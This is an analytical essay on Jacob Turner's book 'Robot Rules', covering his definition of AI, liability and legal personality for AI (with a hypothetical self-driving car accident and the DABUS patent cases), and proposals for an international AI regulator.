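# Jacob Turner's "Robot Rules" and its proposals for regulating artificial intelligence

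## The book and its claim that AI needs new law

*Robot Rules: Regulating Artificial Intelligence* is a book by the English barrister Jacob Turner about how the law should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Palgrave Macmillan published it in November 2018. Turner argues that AI needs new law because, unlike every earlier technology, it makes its own choices, in ways its makers cannot always predict. He wants new public institutions to draft that law, as far as possible across borders and industries.

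Turner qualified as a solicitor-advocate in 2014, worked on disputes at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, and spent 2015 and 2016 as judicial assistant to Lord Mance at the UK Supreme Court. He joined Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers in London, in October 2018. His profile there lists a good deal of AI work, including advice to governments and a Supreme Court appeal over inventions devised by an AI system. But much of his practice is commercial litigation and work for states such as Argentina, Venezuela and India.

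*Robot Rules* grew out of a ten-minute talk that Turner (2019) recalls helping Lord Mance prepare in 2016 for a conference on the future of law. They chose AI regulation as the topic, and two years later Turner had a book of nearly 400 pages. He told The Jewish Chronicle, which dates the episode to 2015, that he had found very little published on AI while researching the talk.

Turner concentrates on three problems, which he calls responsibility, rights and ethics, and sets aside job losses, data privacy and machines taking over the world. Responsibility is the question of who answers for harm that AI causes and who owns the useful things it creates. Rights is the question of whether there are moral or practical grounds for giving AI legal protections, perhaps even legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and sue. Ethics covers how AI should make important choices and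 whether people should keep some decisions away from it.

Turner defines AI, argues that it is new, and works through current liability law, rights and legal personality. He then designs a regulator, and finishes with rules for AI's makers and for the systems themselves. He puts the regulator before the rules because he thinks who writes the rules, and how anyone can uphold them, matters more than what the first draft contains. The best-known rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, from 1942, which Asimov wrote to go wrong because he needed plots. They give a robot no guidance when two people issue contradictory orders, or when someone orders it to steal.

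Turner also thinks the work is urgent. In Palgrave Macmillan's press release for *Robot Rules* (2018), he compares the public to a frog in slowly heating water, because companies release AI in small steps and people fail to notice how much has changed.

### Why a regulator needs a definition

Lawmakers need to define AI, even if authors and researchers do not. Turner remarks that authors write books on energy or medicine without first defining the word, and some AI researchers believe their field has grown faster without an agreed definition. For the law, Turner relies on the legal theorist Lon Fuller, whose eight formal requirements for a legal system include that citizens can find out what the rules are and understand them. A company that cannot tell whether its product is AI cannot choose to comply with a law about AI. A US Supreme Court justice once declined to define hardcore pornography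 and said that he knew it when he saw it. That approach may work for a judge with the film in front of him, but it is little help to an engineer deciding what to build.

Many definitions of AI measure machines against people. The most famous is Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine shows intelligence by passing for a human in written conversation. Turner objects that this rewards impersonation. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 33% of the judges in a University of Reading competition that it was human, helped by its jokes and the excuse that English was not the boy's first language. Looser definitions describe AI as technology that performs tasks which would otherwise require human intelligence. These are circular because they use the word "intelligence" to explain intelligence, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil admitted about his own definition.

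Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars used a definition of this kind, describing AI as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Turner calls this both over- and under-inclusive. It would cover a machine that copied unintelligent human behavior, such as getting bored or forgetting to indicate when changing lanes. It would also cover headlights that come on automatically at night, which mimic a driver reaching for the switch but need only a light sensor and a simple logic gate. Mazsu (2019), in *Jog és a mesterséges intelligencia* ("Law and artificial intelligence"), a Hungarian review of the book, explains that such definitions leave out one of the field's main aims, reaching a goal better than a human would.

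In 2013 Nevada's legislature repealed the wording, including its comparison with people. It instead defined an "autonomous vehicle" as one with technology that can drive it without a human's active control or monitoring. The definition excluded aids such as lane keeping and parking assistance unless they enable the car to drive that way.

Other definitions call a system intelligent if it chooses rational means to its goals, without comparing it to humans. Turner thinks these suit narrow AI, which is built for a set task, better than general AI, which could pursue an unlimited range of goals and set new ones for itself.

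### Turner's definition, word by word

Turner defines AI, for the purpose of regulation only, as "the ability of a non-natural entity to make choices by an evaluative process".

"Non-natural" replaces "artificial" and means synthetic. "Entity" is broad and does not require a body, so software on a server can qualify as well as a robot. "Make choices" does not require the machine to make the final decision. Turner allows in his notes that a driver-assistance system may count as AI even if it only advises the driver, though he adds that the more a human can oversee the process, the less separate law is needed.

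The most important part of Turner's definition of AI is the phrase "evaluative process". Turner describes AI as taking decisions on the basis of principles, and he cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished principles from rules. For Dworkin, a rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has a weight and can be outweighed by another. On this reading, the definition covers programs that balance considerations against one another but excludes those that follow a fixed tree of if-then steps. Neural networks learn numerical weights from data, and Turner sees them as further from a decision tree than older, "symbolic" AI is. He counts a hybrid system as AI if its evaluative part determines the choice.

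Turner's definition of AI does not require consciousness. He would give stronger rights to a machine that could suffer, but he does not limit the term AI to such machines. He also points out that a lack of empathy may make a system more dangerous, which is a reason to regulate it.

Turner's own definition correctly excludes the headlight sensor he uses to criticize Nevada's definition. The sensor has one input and one threshold, so it has no factors to weigh against each other.

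The first of two harder tests of the definition, neither of them Turner's, is a chess program. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is plainly AI under the definition. But a conventional chess engine also scores positions, using what programmers call an evaluation function. It adds up points that its programmers assigned to pieces and king safety, then plays the move with the best score. If such an engine counts as AI, so does a bank's hand-written credit scorecard, and the definition covers a lot of software with none of the independence that Turner's later argument depends on. If the engine does not count, "evaluative" has to refer only to *learned* evaluation, but the definition does not include the word "learned".

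A present-day language-model agent, the other test of Turner's definition, meets it easily. Given an instruction such as "fix this fault", the program works out its own steps, tries them and changes course when they fail. The word "entity" is harder to apply, because one model may run in thousands of copies, inside another company's software and under a customer's instructions, and the choice comes out of the whole arrangement. Turner's wording therefore establishes that AI is present but not which thing is the AI, and anyone drafting a duty or a right would need to know both. He expects some vagueness at the edges. He treats the definition as a core and would let interpreters consider legislative history and the problem that lawmakers meant to solve.

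### The argument that AI is new

Defining AI gives lawmakers something to regulate, but it does not show that they need new law. Turner makes a separate argument for that, roughly as follows.

1. In law, humans are the ones who choose.
2. AI makes moral choices.
3. AI develops independently of its makers.
4. So the legal concepts of agency (the capacity to choose how to act in the light of rules) and causation, which assume a human chooser, fail when AI acts.

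Companies are legal persons but not human, so they look like a counterexample to the first premise. In his foreword, Lord Neuberger, a former President of the UK Supreme Court, gives the usual reply that a company can act only through people. According to Mazsu, Turner compares AI with states, companies and animals, and finds animals the closest match. Animals make decisions on their own but cannot think through the legal consequences.

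For the second premise, Turner uses the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In Turner's version, a child steps into the road, and a driverless car must either hit the child or swerve into a barrier and perhaps kill its passenger. Dent-Spargo (2019), in *Robot Rules Review*, concedes that the situation may look extreme but thinks it exposes the mechanism behind every moral decision a machine will have to make.

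It is less clear that the car itself decides. *Why we need robot rules*, Turner's article for the website Legal Futures, mentions that Germany's transport ministry issued guidance on such collisions to car manufacturers. If engineers follow that guidance and program the answer in advance, they make the moral choice and the car carries it out. Turner's argument requires the system to have developed beyond what the engineers programmed, so the second premise depends heavily on the third.

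His evidence is best for the third. Michael Cross, reviewing the book for the Law Gazette, repeats Turner's point that a bicycle will not redesign itself to go faster, but a machine-learning program can teach itself to play better chess. Turner's favourite example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. One of its moves baffled even its programmers and turned out hours later to have won the game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules but no records of human play, and beat the earlier version by 100 games to nil. Turner adds that some AI systems can now develop other AI, and that users increasingly shape a system themselves, which is more like training a dog than writing code. He compares designers to parents, whose children at some point become responsible for themselves.

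But AlphaGo supports Turner's argument less than he wants. Its makers did not foresee the move, but they had set its goal and the board it played on, and it was clearly their program. A system that keeps learning while a customer uses it is a better example, because its maker may not know how it has changed.

Mazsu reports that Turner sets three conditions for legal causation: there must be a free act, the person acting must have known or ought to have known its likely consequences, and no later act may break the chain. If these conditions are applied to a programmer (the application is not Turner's), the first holds, the second is doubtful, and the third depends on whether the machine's own choice counts as an intervening act. If it does, the chain ends at something no court can hold to account. But Turner also accepts, in Mazsu's account, that causation has no objective test and that countries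 settle it differently for social and economic reasons. Judges have always adjusted causation to suit policy and could presumably do so again. "Fail" is therefore too strong for the fourth step. Turner himself calls current legal systems "only partially equipped", and the summary of his liability chapter, *Responsibility for AI*, finds "difficulties" in applying each set of existing rules.

### Courts or legislators

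If the old legal concepts still work, even with difficulty, perhaps judges can extend them case by case. *Robot Rules* gives this view little attention, but others have argued it with some force. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, describes a pattern running from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. It argues that the resulting statutes protect established firms, discourage experiment and replace long-standing principles with brittle special rules. It holds that the common law, which judges build up through decided cases, already contains the best tools for governing new technology.

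Another advantage of the incremental approach is that a court can decide whether someone took reasonable care without defining AI. Turner's own first chapter shows that defining AI in law can be difficult. Nevada's legislature tried, but within two years it had to replace its definition with a definition of a vehicle.

Turner replies that test cases are rarely a good way to make new policy, especially where the decision is ethical or affects society at large. He expects litigation to produce haphazard and contradictory law, and wants governments to work out the rules beforehand with companies, academics, lawyers and the public. His argument is persuasive for questions like that of the driverless car and the child, which a judge meets only after a crash, hearing from two parties and unable to consult anyone else. It is weaker on who pays for the damage, which courts have long decided. Nevada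 took two years to correct its embarrassing mistake, but it did not have to wait, as a court must, for someone to suffer harm and sue.

The camps also disagree less than the book's rhetoric suggests. Turner says that the new rules could take the form of amendments to existing laws. According to SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2022), Simon Chesterman's later book *We, the Robots?* starts with existing legal tools and examines how they can be adapted and what more is needed. Much of the remaining dispute is over who should adapt the law, and whether they should do it before or after harm occurs.

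### Reception

In his foreword, Lord Neuberger calls the book "very timely, thought-provoking and significant" and Turner's definition of AI "rather satisfying". He also finds the case for legislation over judge-made law convincing. Forewords are usually friendly, but his agreement on this point is notable because he spent five years as head of the court system that Turner would rather not rely on.

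Cross's support carries more weight because, as he writes in the Law Gazette, he opened the book "instinctively hostile" to a new body of regulation for AI and had changed his mind by the end. He still doubts Turner's use of the space treaties as a model for international agreement.

Dent-Spargo, in the *Robotics Law Journal*, admires the book and offers the most useful criticisms of it. He finds the argument against incremental change convincing, but says this is to be expected because Turner, after an initial discussion, presents no arguments for incremental change. He would also have liked a few concrete recommendations throughout the book and a proper concluding chapter instead of a roughly two-page epilogue.

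The academic response was also favourable. Mazsu, a doctoral student at the University of Debrecen, thinks the book's greatest merit is that it puts the legal questions about AI into a single systematic framework, though he regards the last full chapter, on rules for AI systems, as mostly a collection of ideas. *Book Review* (2019), from the intellectual property blog IPKat, mostly summarises the book, and recommends it to both experts and beginners. None of these reviewers examines the novelty argument premise by premise. According to a notice from Fountain Court Chambers, the senior judges Lord Hodge and Lord Sales have cited the book in speeches, though not in judgments.

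Palgrave Macmillan's page for *Robot Rules* (2019) calls for more caution. It quotes Dent-Spargo's opening praise and Cross's change of mind but omits the reservations both expressed. It also lists as a review some lines from the website Phys.org that repeat Palgrave's press release almost word for word.

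## Who answers for what AI does, and whether AI could be a legal person

A hypothetical accident can test Turner's claim that existing law has difficulty with AI. Suppose a car is driving itself through a town while its owner reads in the front seat. It swerves onto a cycle path to get round a parked van and breaks a cyclist's leg. No engineer programmed it to use cycle paths, and it never used one in testing.

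### One accident under five sets of rules

Under negligence law, the person whose carelessness caused the injury pays damages. The cyclist has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury. The owner has a good defence if the manufacturer sold the car as needing no supervision. The manufacturer will argue that it tested the car thoroughly and that nobody could have predicted this manoeuvre.

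That reply is weaker than it sounds, because English courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone foresaw exactly how it would happen. A car hitting a cyclist is a highly foreseeable accident. The cyclist's main difficulty is showing what the engineers should have done differently, which may take expensive experts and access to the company's data. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, has proposed comparing the machine's conduct with that of a "reasonable computer" instead. Turner objects in his notes that this cannot work until the industry agrees on technical standards.

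Product liability suits the cyclist better, because the producer pays even if it was not careless. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which Britain implemented through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, she must prove that the car was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this defect injured her. But the producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the car on the market, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences are awkward to apply to a car that changes after sale. Turner criticises another of the directive's rules, that a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later. He thinks this suits ordinary industrial goods but not software, whose users rightly expect constant updates and fixes.

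Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, as when an employer answers for an employee. If a taxi firm ran the car, the cyclist would have to show that the car committed a wrong, that its relationship with the firm resembled employment, and that the wrong was closely connected with the car's job. Unforeseeable behaviour matters little here. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), which Turner cites, the House of Lords made a children's boarding house answer for abuse by its warden, whose job was to look after the children. The obstacle is the first requirement, because in English law only a legal person can commit a wrong, and the car is a thing. The French Civil Code avoids this problem because, in the article Turner quotes, it makes people answer both for those they are responsible for and for "things" in their custody.

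Compulsory insurance gets the cyclist her money fastest. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, she has to prove only that an insured automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer then pays, even if no one could have foreseen the swerve, less a deduction if she was partly to blame. But Turner complains that the hard questions have been "just kicked down the road", because the insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

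Turner is right that the insurer's claim still depends on negligence and product liability. But the Act does more than he allows, because it moves the dispute from an injured cyclist to two companies that can afford it and can settle it in advance by contract. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept all liability for its cars in autonomous mode. The Act leaves open who finally bears the cost, which matters mainly because whoever bears it has the strongest reason to make the car safer.

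A no-fault scheme can compensate victims without identifying a responsible party. New Zealand's Accident Compensation scheme, which is funded by levies, would pay the cyclist on proof that she had suffered an accidental injury, but she would generally lose the right to sue for compensation. Because she need not prove fault, a machine's unpredictability poses no legal problem. The obvious objection is that a manufacturer has less reason to be careful if a public fund pays for its mistakes. In his notes, Turner cites work by the legal scholar Donald Harris, who favoured replacing personal injury claims with such a scheme and found the evidence inconclusive on whether damages deter carelessness.

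In every area of law he surveys, Turner finds the same tension over whether to treat AI as a thing or as a person. The cyclist's case only partly supports this. Product liability treats the car as a thing, and vicarious liability requires treating it as something like a person, but insurance and no-fault compensation work without deciding which it is.

### The law in 2026

The EU has since fixed much of its product liability law through a revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared later if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may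 presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

The other half of the EU's plan was an AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have helped victims prove negligence by giving them access to evidence and by presuming, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims over AI still depend on each country's own law.

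Great Britain kept the older product rules but went further on cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The insurer still pays the cyclist under the 2018 Act.

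These reforms improve the victim's position without making the car a legal person. As Turner advises, legislators wrote them before the courts had many such accidents to consider.

### Moral rights and legal personality

Whether the law should make a machine a legal person is a separate question from whether it deserves protection for its own sake, though people often confuse the two. Existing law already separates them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) mentions a river in New Zealand that is a legal person, though presumably it feels nothing. He also describes a New York case in which campaigners sought the release of captive chimpanzees. The court did not dispute the animals' advanced cognitive abilities or self-awareness, but refused them legal personality because they could not bear legal duties. Chesterman calls this a curious reason,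 since infants and people in comas cannot bear them either.

Turner considers four grounds for giving AI rights: its capacity to feel pain, human compassion, its value to humanity, and the merging of people with machines, as in cyborgs. In 2018 he thought AI lacked the consciousness needed to deserve protection for its own sake, but that this might change. Compassion could produce legal protection sooner. Chesterman expects laws against mistreating "social robots", modelled on animal cruelty laws. People's feelings about the robots would drive these laws, however simple the robots' inner workings. Such a law could protect a robot that is still somebody's property, as animal cruelty laws protect dogs.

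Turner treats legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and as a fiction that a society uses for its own purposes. The bundle can vary; American companies, for example, have some constitutional rights but cannot claim the right against self-incrimination. An AI with legal personality could therefore own property without being able to vote or marry. Turner thinks either the practical difficulty of assigning responsibility or the moral rights of AI, if it has any, could justify granting it legal personality.

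### The practical case and its critics

The main practical argument for personality is that it would fill the accountability gap, the cases in which AI causes harm and no existing rule fairly makes anyone answerable. The cyclist would sue the car. In his foreword to *Robot Rules*, Lord Neuberger finds "real logical attraction" in the idea, because AI, unlike a company, can act on its own initiative. Turner's other practical grounds include encouraging innovation and sharing out the proceeds of what AI creates. Companies suggest how the first of these might work: limited liability caps what investors can lose, which makes them readier to take risks. (Turner remarks that limited liability companies are thousands of years old, which is a considerable exaggeration. Britain made limited liability generally available in 1855.)

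A judgment against a self-driving car is worthless if the car owns nothing. Turner therefore lists the ability to hold assets among the helpful features of any scheme for giving AI legal personality, along with rights, obligations and verifiable identification or registration. Registration would matter a great deal for software, because a claimant would need to know which of many identical copies she was suing.

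The strongest objection is that people would use AI persons to escape their own liabilities, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). A manufacturer could make each car a separate legal person with little money, and the cyclist would lose the defendant most able to pay. Chesterman agrees that producers and users are more likely to benefit. He thinks the accountability gaps are often overstated and that existing legal forms could deal with any real ones.

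Chesterman, citing Turner's book, also raises a possible defence. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", looking behind a company to the people who control it, and they could do the same with an AI system. If a human could manipulate the system to avoid liability, that might itself suggest that the system did not deserve separate personality. But veil-piercing is very narrow in English law. In *Petrodel v Prest* (2013), which Turner cites, Lord Sumption called the company's separate personality the "whole foundation" of English company and insolvency law, and confined veil-piercing essentially to people using a company to evade obligations they already had. A manufacturer that set up a thinly funded shell company before any accident would probably be safe from it.

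Legislators could instead require every AI person to hold enough money or insurance to pay its victims. That would protect the cyclist, but her protection would come from the insurance rather than from the AI's legal personality. Chesterman similarly argues that if a central fund paid victims, personality "would be a mere formality". The 2018 Act already lets her claim from an insurer without making the AI a legal person.

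In 2018, AI experts raised a different objection in an open letter to the European Commission, which the European Parliament had asked to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. According to Raconteur, the letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries. They called legal personality for robots inappropriate on ethical and legal grounds, partly because a status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights. Turner has a good reply to that part. Giving AI legal personality does not mean treating it as human, just as a company can own property without being thought to have human dignity. Chesterman also suspects that the signatories assumed the status must bring every human right. But Turner's reply does not address the fear of one signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, that companies could "slime out of their responsibilities".

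It is also unclear whether punishing an AI system with legal personality would achieve much. Fines on companies, when they work, do so by influencing the managers who run them. As Chesterman points out, a fine would deter an AI system only if its programming made it pursue money without regard to the criminal law. Engineers can reprogram a system to change its behavior, and a regulator can order a recall, both without a trial.

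### The domino forecast

Turner predicted in 2018 that one country granting AI legal personality would be enough to start a "domino effect". The first would be a small state that could legislate quickly, perhaps Singapore, Malta or the British Virgin Islands, and others would follow to avoid losing business. He added that EU members already have to recognise companies registered in other member states.

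The part about recognition is plausible, because English courts once accepted an Indian temple as a legal person on the grounds that Indian law did. They might do the same for an AI that foreign law treats as a person. Company law may even offer AI another route to legal personality. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form a limited liability company in certain US states, put an AI system in control and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this needs a "somewhat tortured" reading of the statutes.

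But no country appears to have made AI a legal person yet. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, and Tokyo gave a chatbot official "residency" in the same year. Chesterman dismisses both as gimmicks. The European Parliament, once the idea's most prominent supporter, had moved away from it by April 2020, when a draft report on intellectual property opposed giving AI any kind of personality.

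Some American states have legislated in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personality to AI. These laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, so they reflect a dispute over the legal status of nature as much as a considered view of AI. They suggest that Turner overestimated the commercial advantage of being the first country to grant AI personality, though they do not refute his prediction, which was about what would happen once a country had done so. No government has had much to gain from going first, partly because a business that wants its software to trade or sign contracts can already do this through an ordinary company.

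### Thaler's machine and the patent courts

Turner was one of the lawyers in litigation over who owns what AI creates. According to the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Stephen Thaler applied for two UK patents in October and November 2018, as *Robot Rules* was coming out. One was for a food or drink container and the other for a light beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. Thaler stated that he was not the inventor and that his AI system, DABUS, had devised both after training only in general knowledge of the field. He claimed the patents as DABUS's owner.

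The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". An applicant must name the person he believes to be the inventor and, if that is someone else, explain how he acquired the right to the patent. Otherwise the application counts as withdrawn. The patent office rejected Thaler's forms in 2019, and the High Court and the Court of Appeal upheld its decision. One appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, accepted that DABUS could not be an inventor in law but dissented on the result. Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal decides on whether DABUS is a patent inventor* explains that he thought Thaler had met the requirement by honestly stating what he believed.

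Turner represented Thaler in the Supreme Court with Robert Jehan and Abbott, the proponent of the "reasonable computer". A barrister presents the client's case, so Turner's submissions are not evidence of his own opinions. Thaler was also not asking the court to make DABUS a legal person, since he wanted the patents for himself.

On 20 December 2023 the five judges unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal. According to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), Lord Kitchin held that an inventor under the Act must be a natural person, and DABUS was not a person of any kind. Owning a machine did not entitle Thaler to inventions that the machine made. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin's warning that the appeal did not concern the broader question of whether advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable. No court had examined whether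 DABUS really devised anything, and the judges took Thaler's account as true. Lord Kitchin remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor using a sophisticated tool.

Two days later Thaler named himself as inventor on a related application, but attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In the High Court, Turner argued that the application was in time. Abbott argued that Thaler could reasonably believe himself to be the inventor, and suggested that training a system, owning it or causing it to produce the invention might be enough. On 1 September 2025 the deputy judge, Michael Tappin, rejected both arguments. Thaler's own statement identified DABUS as the deviser, so the claim that he was the inventor was "obviously defective". On 21 November 2025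 Tappin refused permission to appeal, though Thaler, who had by then changed lawyers, could still ask the Court of Appeal for it.

Courts in other countries have been more generous on similar facts. Germany's Federal Supreme Court accepted Thaler as inventor alongside a statement that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. A Swiss court held that he qualified because he had supplied data and training and had recognised the result as an invention. Tappin found these decisions interesting but noted that they arose under different legislation.

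In Britain, an applicant who lets a machine do the inventing can get past this stage by not mentioning it. The patent office's counsel had told the Supreme Court that the office would have raised no objection if Thaler had named himself at the start. Tappin acknowledged that a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might deserve consideration, but said this was not a matter for him. The litigation is a fair example of Turner's complaint about leaving policy to test cases. After nearly seven years of applications and appeals, the courts had settled the meaning of a form and left the policy to Parliament.

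Parliament has dealt with a similar question in copyright law without making AI a legal person. Under 1988 legislation, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation.

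## An international regulator for AI

The judges who rejected DABUS left the policy to Parliament, which can decide only for Britain. Thaler had received different answers in Germany and Switzerland. Turner wants public institutions that work across borders to write the main rules for AI.

### Institutions before rules

Turner asks who should write the rules for AI before asking what they should contain. Dent-Spargo reports that Turner illustrates this with Asimov's Laws, which have gaps and which nobody is responsible for interpreting or correcting. Better drafting would close some of the gaps, but new ones would open as the robots changed, so the rules need a body that can keep revising them. Cross, in the Law Gazette, calls this "the positivist approach", after the theory that a rule is law because of who made it and how, regardless of its merits.

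Others have since reached a similar view. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that most work on governing AI concerns the content of the rules. She argues that law must also create the means of making and applying them, such as registers of the most advanced models and of autonomous agents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *New rules?* (2024) drew lessons for Britain from three other regulatory regimes, the first being that AI regulation needs independent institutions with enough resources and statutory backing.

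But it is hard to design an institution without knowing what it will enforce. An agency needs engineers and a right of entry to inspect data centres, for example, but not to publish ethical principles. In practice, designing a regulator and writing its rules go together, and Turner himself follows his chapter on the regulator with two on possible rules.

### Who should write the rules

Turner wants public bodies, not private companies, to write the principles. A company that writes its own rules has an interest in the result, and its competitors may ignore them. The best counterexample is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where more than a hundred biologists drew up guidelines for gene-splicing, including a halt to experiments they could not safely contain. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or funding conditions. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, doubts that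 AI researchers could repeat this. Almost all the biologists worked for public institutions, and most of the leading ones could attend a single meeting, whereas AI developers are scattered and compete with each other. He would still leave much of everyday risk management to industry standards, because they change faster than laws.

Public bodies also know less than the companies. In a later essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. He describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when applying existing law to technology companies. This gap in expertise is a serious problem for Turner's regulator, which would have to recruit from the firms it supervises or pay to train its own experts.

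Turner's second preference is for rules that apply across industries. He expects AI to move gradually from narrow systems towards general ones, and a system that can both draft contracts and read medical scans does not fall under any one industry's regulator. A writer in The Spectator Australia objects that electricity was dangerous too, and imagines a Department of Electricity in 1900 writing a single code for houses, airplanes, telephones and toys. The comparison is a good argument against a single code for every use of AI, since a toy and an airplane need different safety rules. It is less convincing for faults in a model that many industries share, because a hospital regulator and a bank regulator would each see only part of the problem. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* takes a position between the two, suggesting that Britain may eventually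 need a new regulator for safety issues that cut across sectors but are specific to the most advanced AI.

Turner also prefers legislation to judge-made law, mainly because he distrusts test cases as a way of making policy. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper that shares his book's subtitle, gives him some support, as it found that a few early decisions on AI showed a complete lack of technological expertise. However, it also called for policymakers to improve their expertise, so moving from courts to legislatures would not solve the problem. A better reason to prefer legislation, given Turner's aims, is that a judgment normally binds only one country's courts. Courts in different countries might slowly converge on the same answer, but nobody can require them to do so.

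### The case for going international

Turner told The Jewish Chronicle that if each country adopts its own rules for AI, or none, humanity will bring on itself "the curse of Babel". In the biblical story, the builders of Babel lost the ability to work together.

*Robot Rules* gives three reasons for an international agency: national borders are arbitrary, uncertainty is costly, and companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. Software can run in one country on behalf of a customer in another, and Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful system to any particular jurisdiction. Uncertainty also costs honest companies money, because a firm selling in thirty countries has to learn the rules in each and guess what the countries without any will do next.

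On regulatory arbitrage, Chinmayi Arun argues in the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025) that AI companies "exploit and experiment on vulnerable populations in permissive regulatory environments". According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, most states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, so the threat that companies will leave can be enough to weaken the rules at home.

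Mistakes in a single international code apply everywhere. Nevada's poor definition of AI affected one state for two years. If a treaty had contained that definition, dozens of governments would have had to agree on the correction. A single code would also prevent countries from trying different rules and learning from each other.

### Two precedents for agreement

States may refuse to support an international regulator. In 2018, Canada and France led an effort to create an AI regulator backed by the G7 group of rich democracies. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* reports that the United States blocked it, arguing that it would hold back American innovation. The following year, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adopted non-binding principles instead. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that many nations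 would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries advance.

Turner's answer is that states have cooperated on new technology before, and he offers two examples.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system of internet domain names. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, had largely run the system under US government contracts. In 1998 the government turned to ICANN, a new non-profit company, but kept a supervisory contract until 2016. Engineers, businesses and ordinary users take part in ICANN's decisions, and governments advise through a committee. ICANN has real power because the companies that sell most domain names need contracts with it.

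ICANN shows that a technical body can become independent of a single government. But the internet needs a single master list of names, since otherwise the same address could lead to two different websites, so a country that left the system would mostly harm itself. AI has no such list, and a model works just as well in a country that ignores everyone else's rules. ICANN is also an odd example for a public regulator to follow because it is a private company, and it manages names without controlling most of what people do on websites. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that the open internet ICANN helped to preserve also allowed the spread of tools for surveillance and for selling people's attention.

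The Outer Space Treaty is closer to what Turner wants. *Who governs space* traces it to an effort at the height of the Cold War to stop any one country from monopolising space. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in December 1966, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature the next month. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. It also makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space, a useful idea for AI. Later agreements added details, including a 1972 convention on liability. Canada relied on that convention when a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over its north in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. But agreeing on principles first and details later stopped working when countries had more to lose. No major space power has ratified the 1979 Moon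 Agreement, which called for an international system to govern mining there.

Turner is encouraged that rivals signed the treaty in the middle of the space race. Cross, in the Law Gazette, is less sure. He says both superpowers had their own reasons for presenting space as a peaceful scientific endeavour, while they carried out covert research "in blatant breach" of the treaty's principles. "Breach" is probably too strong, because the treaty does not forbid military satellites. Selfish motives are not a defect either, because a treaty that suits its members is more likely to last.

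When they agreed to the treaty, neither superpower had much need for bombs in orbit, since each could already reach the other with missiles from the ground. Each could also track the other's launches. Under an agreement to restrict advanced AI, rivals would have to limit something they both badly want, and a training run inside a data centre is much harder to observe than a rocket. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for banning things that neither side values much than for a general code.

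### The legal tools

Turner describes several ways to make international rules easier to accept. One is subsidiarity, which means taking each decision at the most local level that can deal with it. A town or a country can decide whether robots may work in its care homes, but it cannot do much alone about a dangerous model that anyone can download. Subsidiarity reduces the risk of a worldwide mistake because fewer decisions are made for the whole world.

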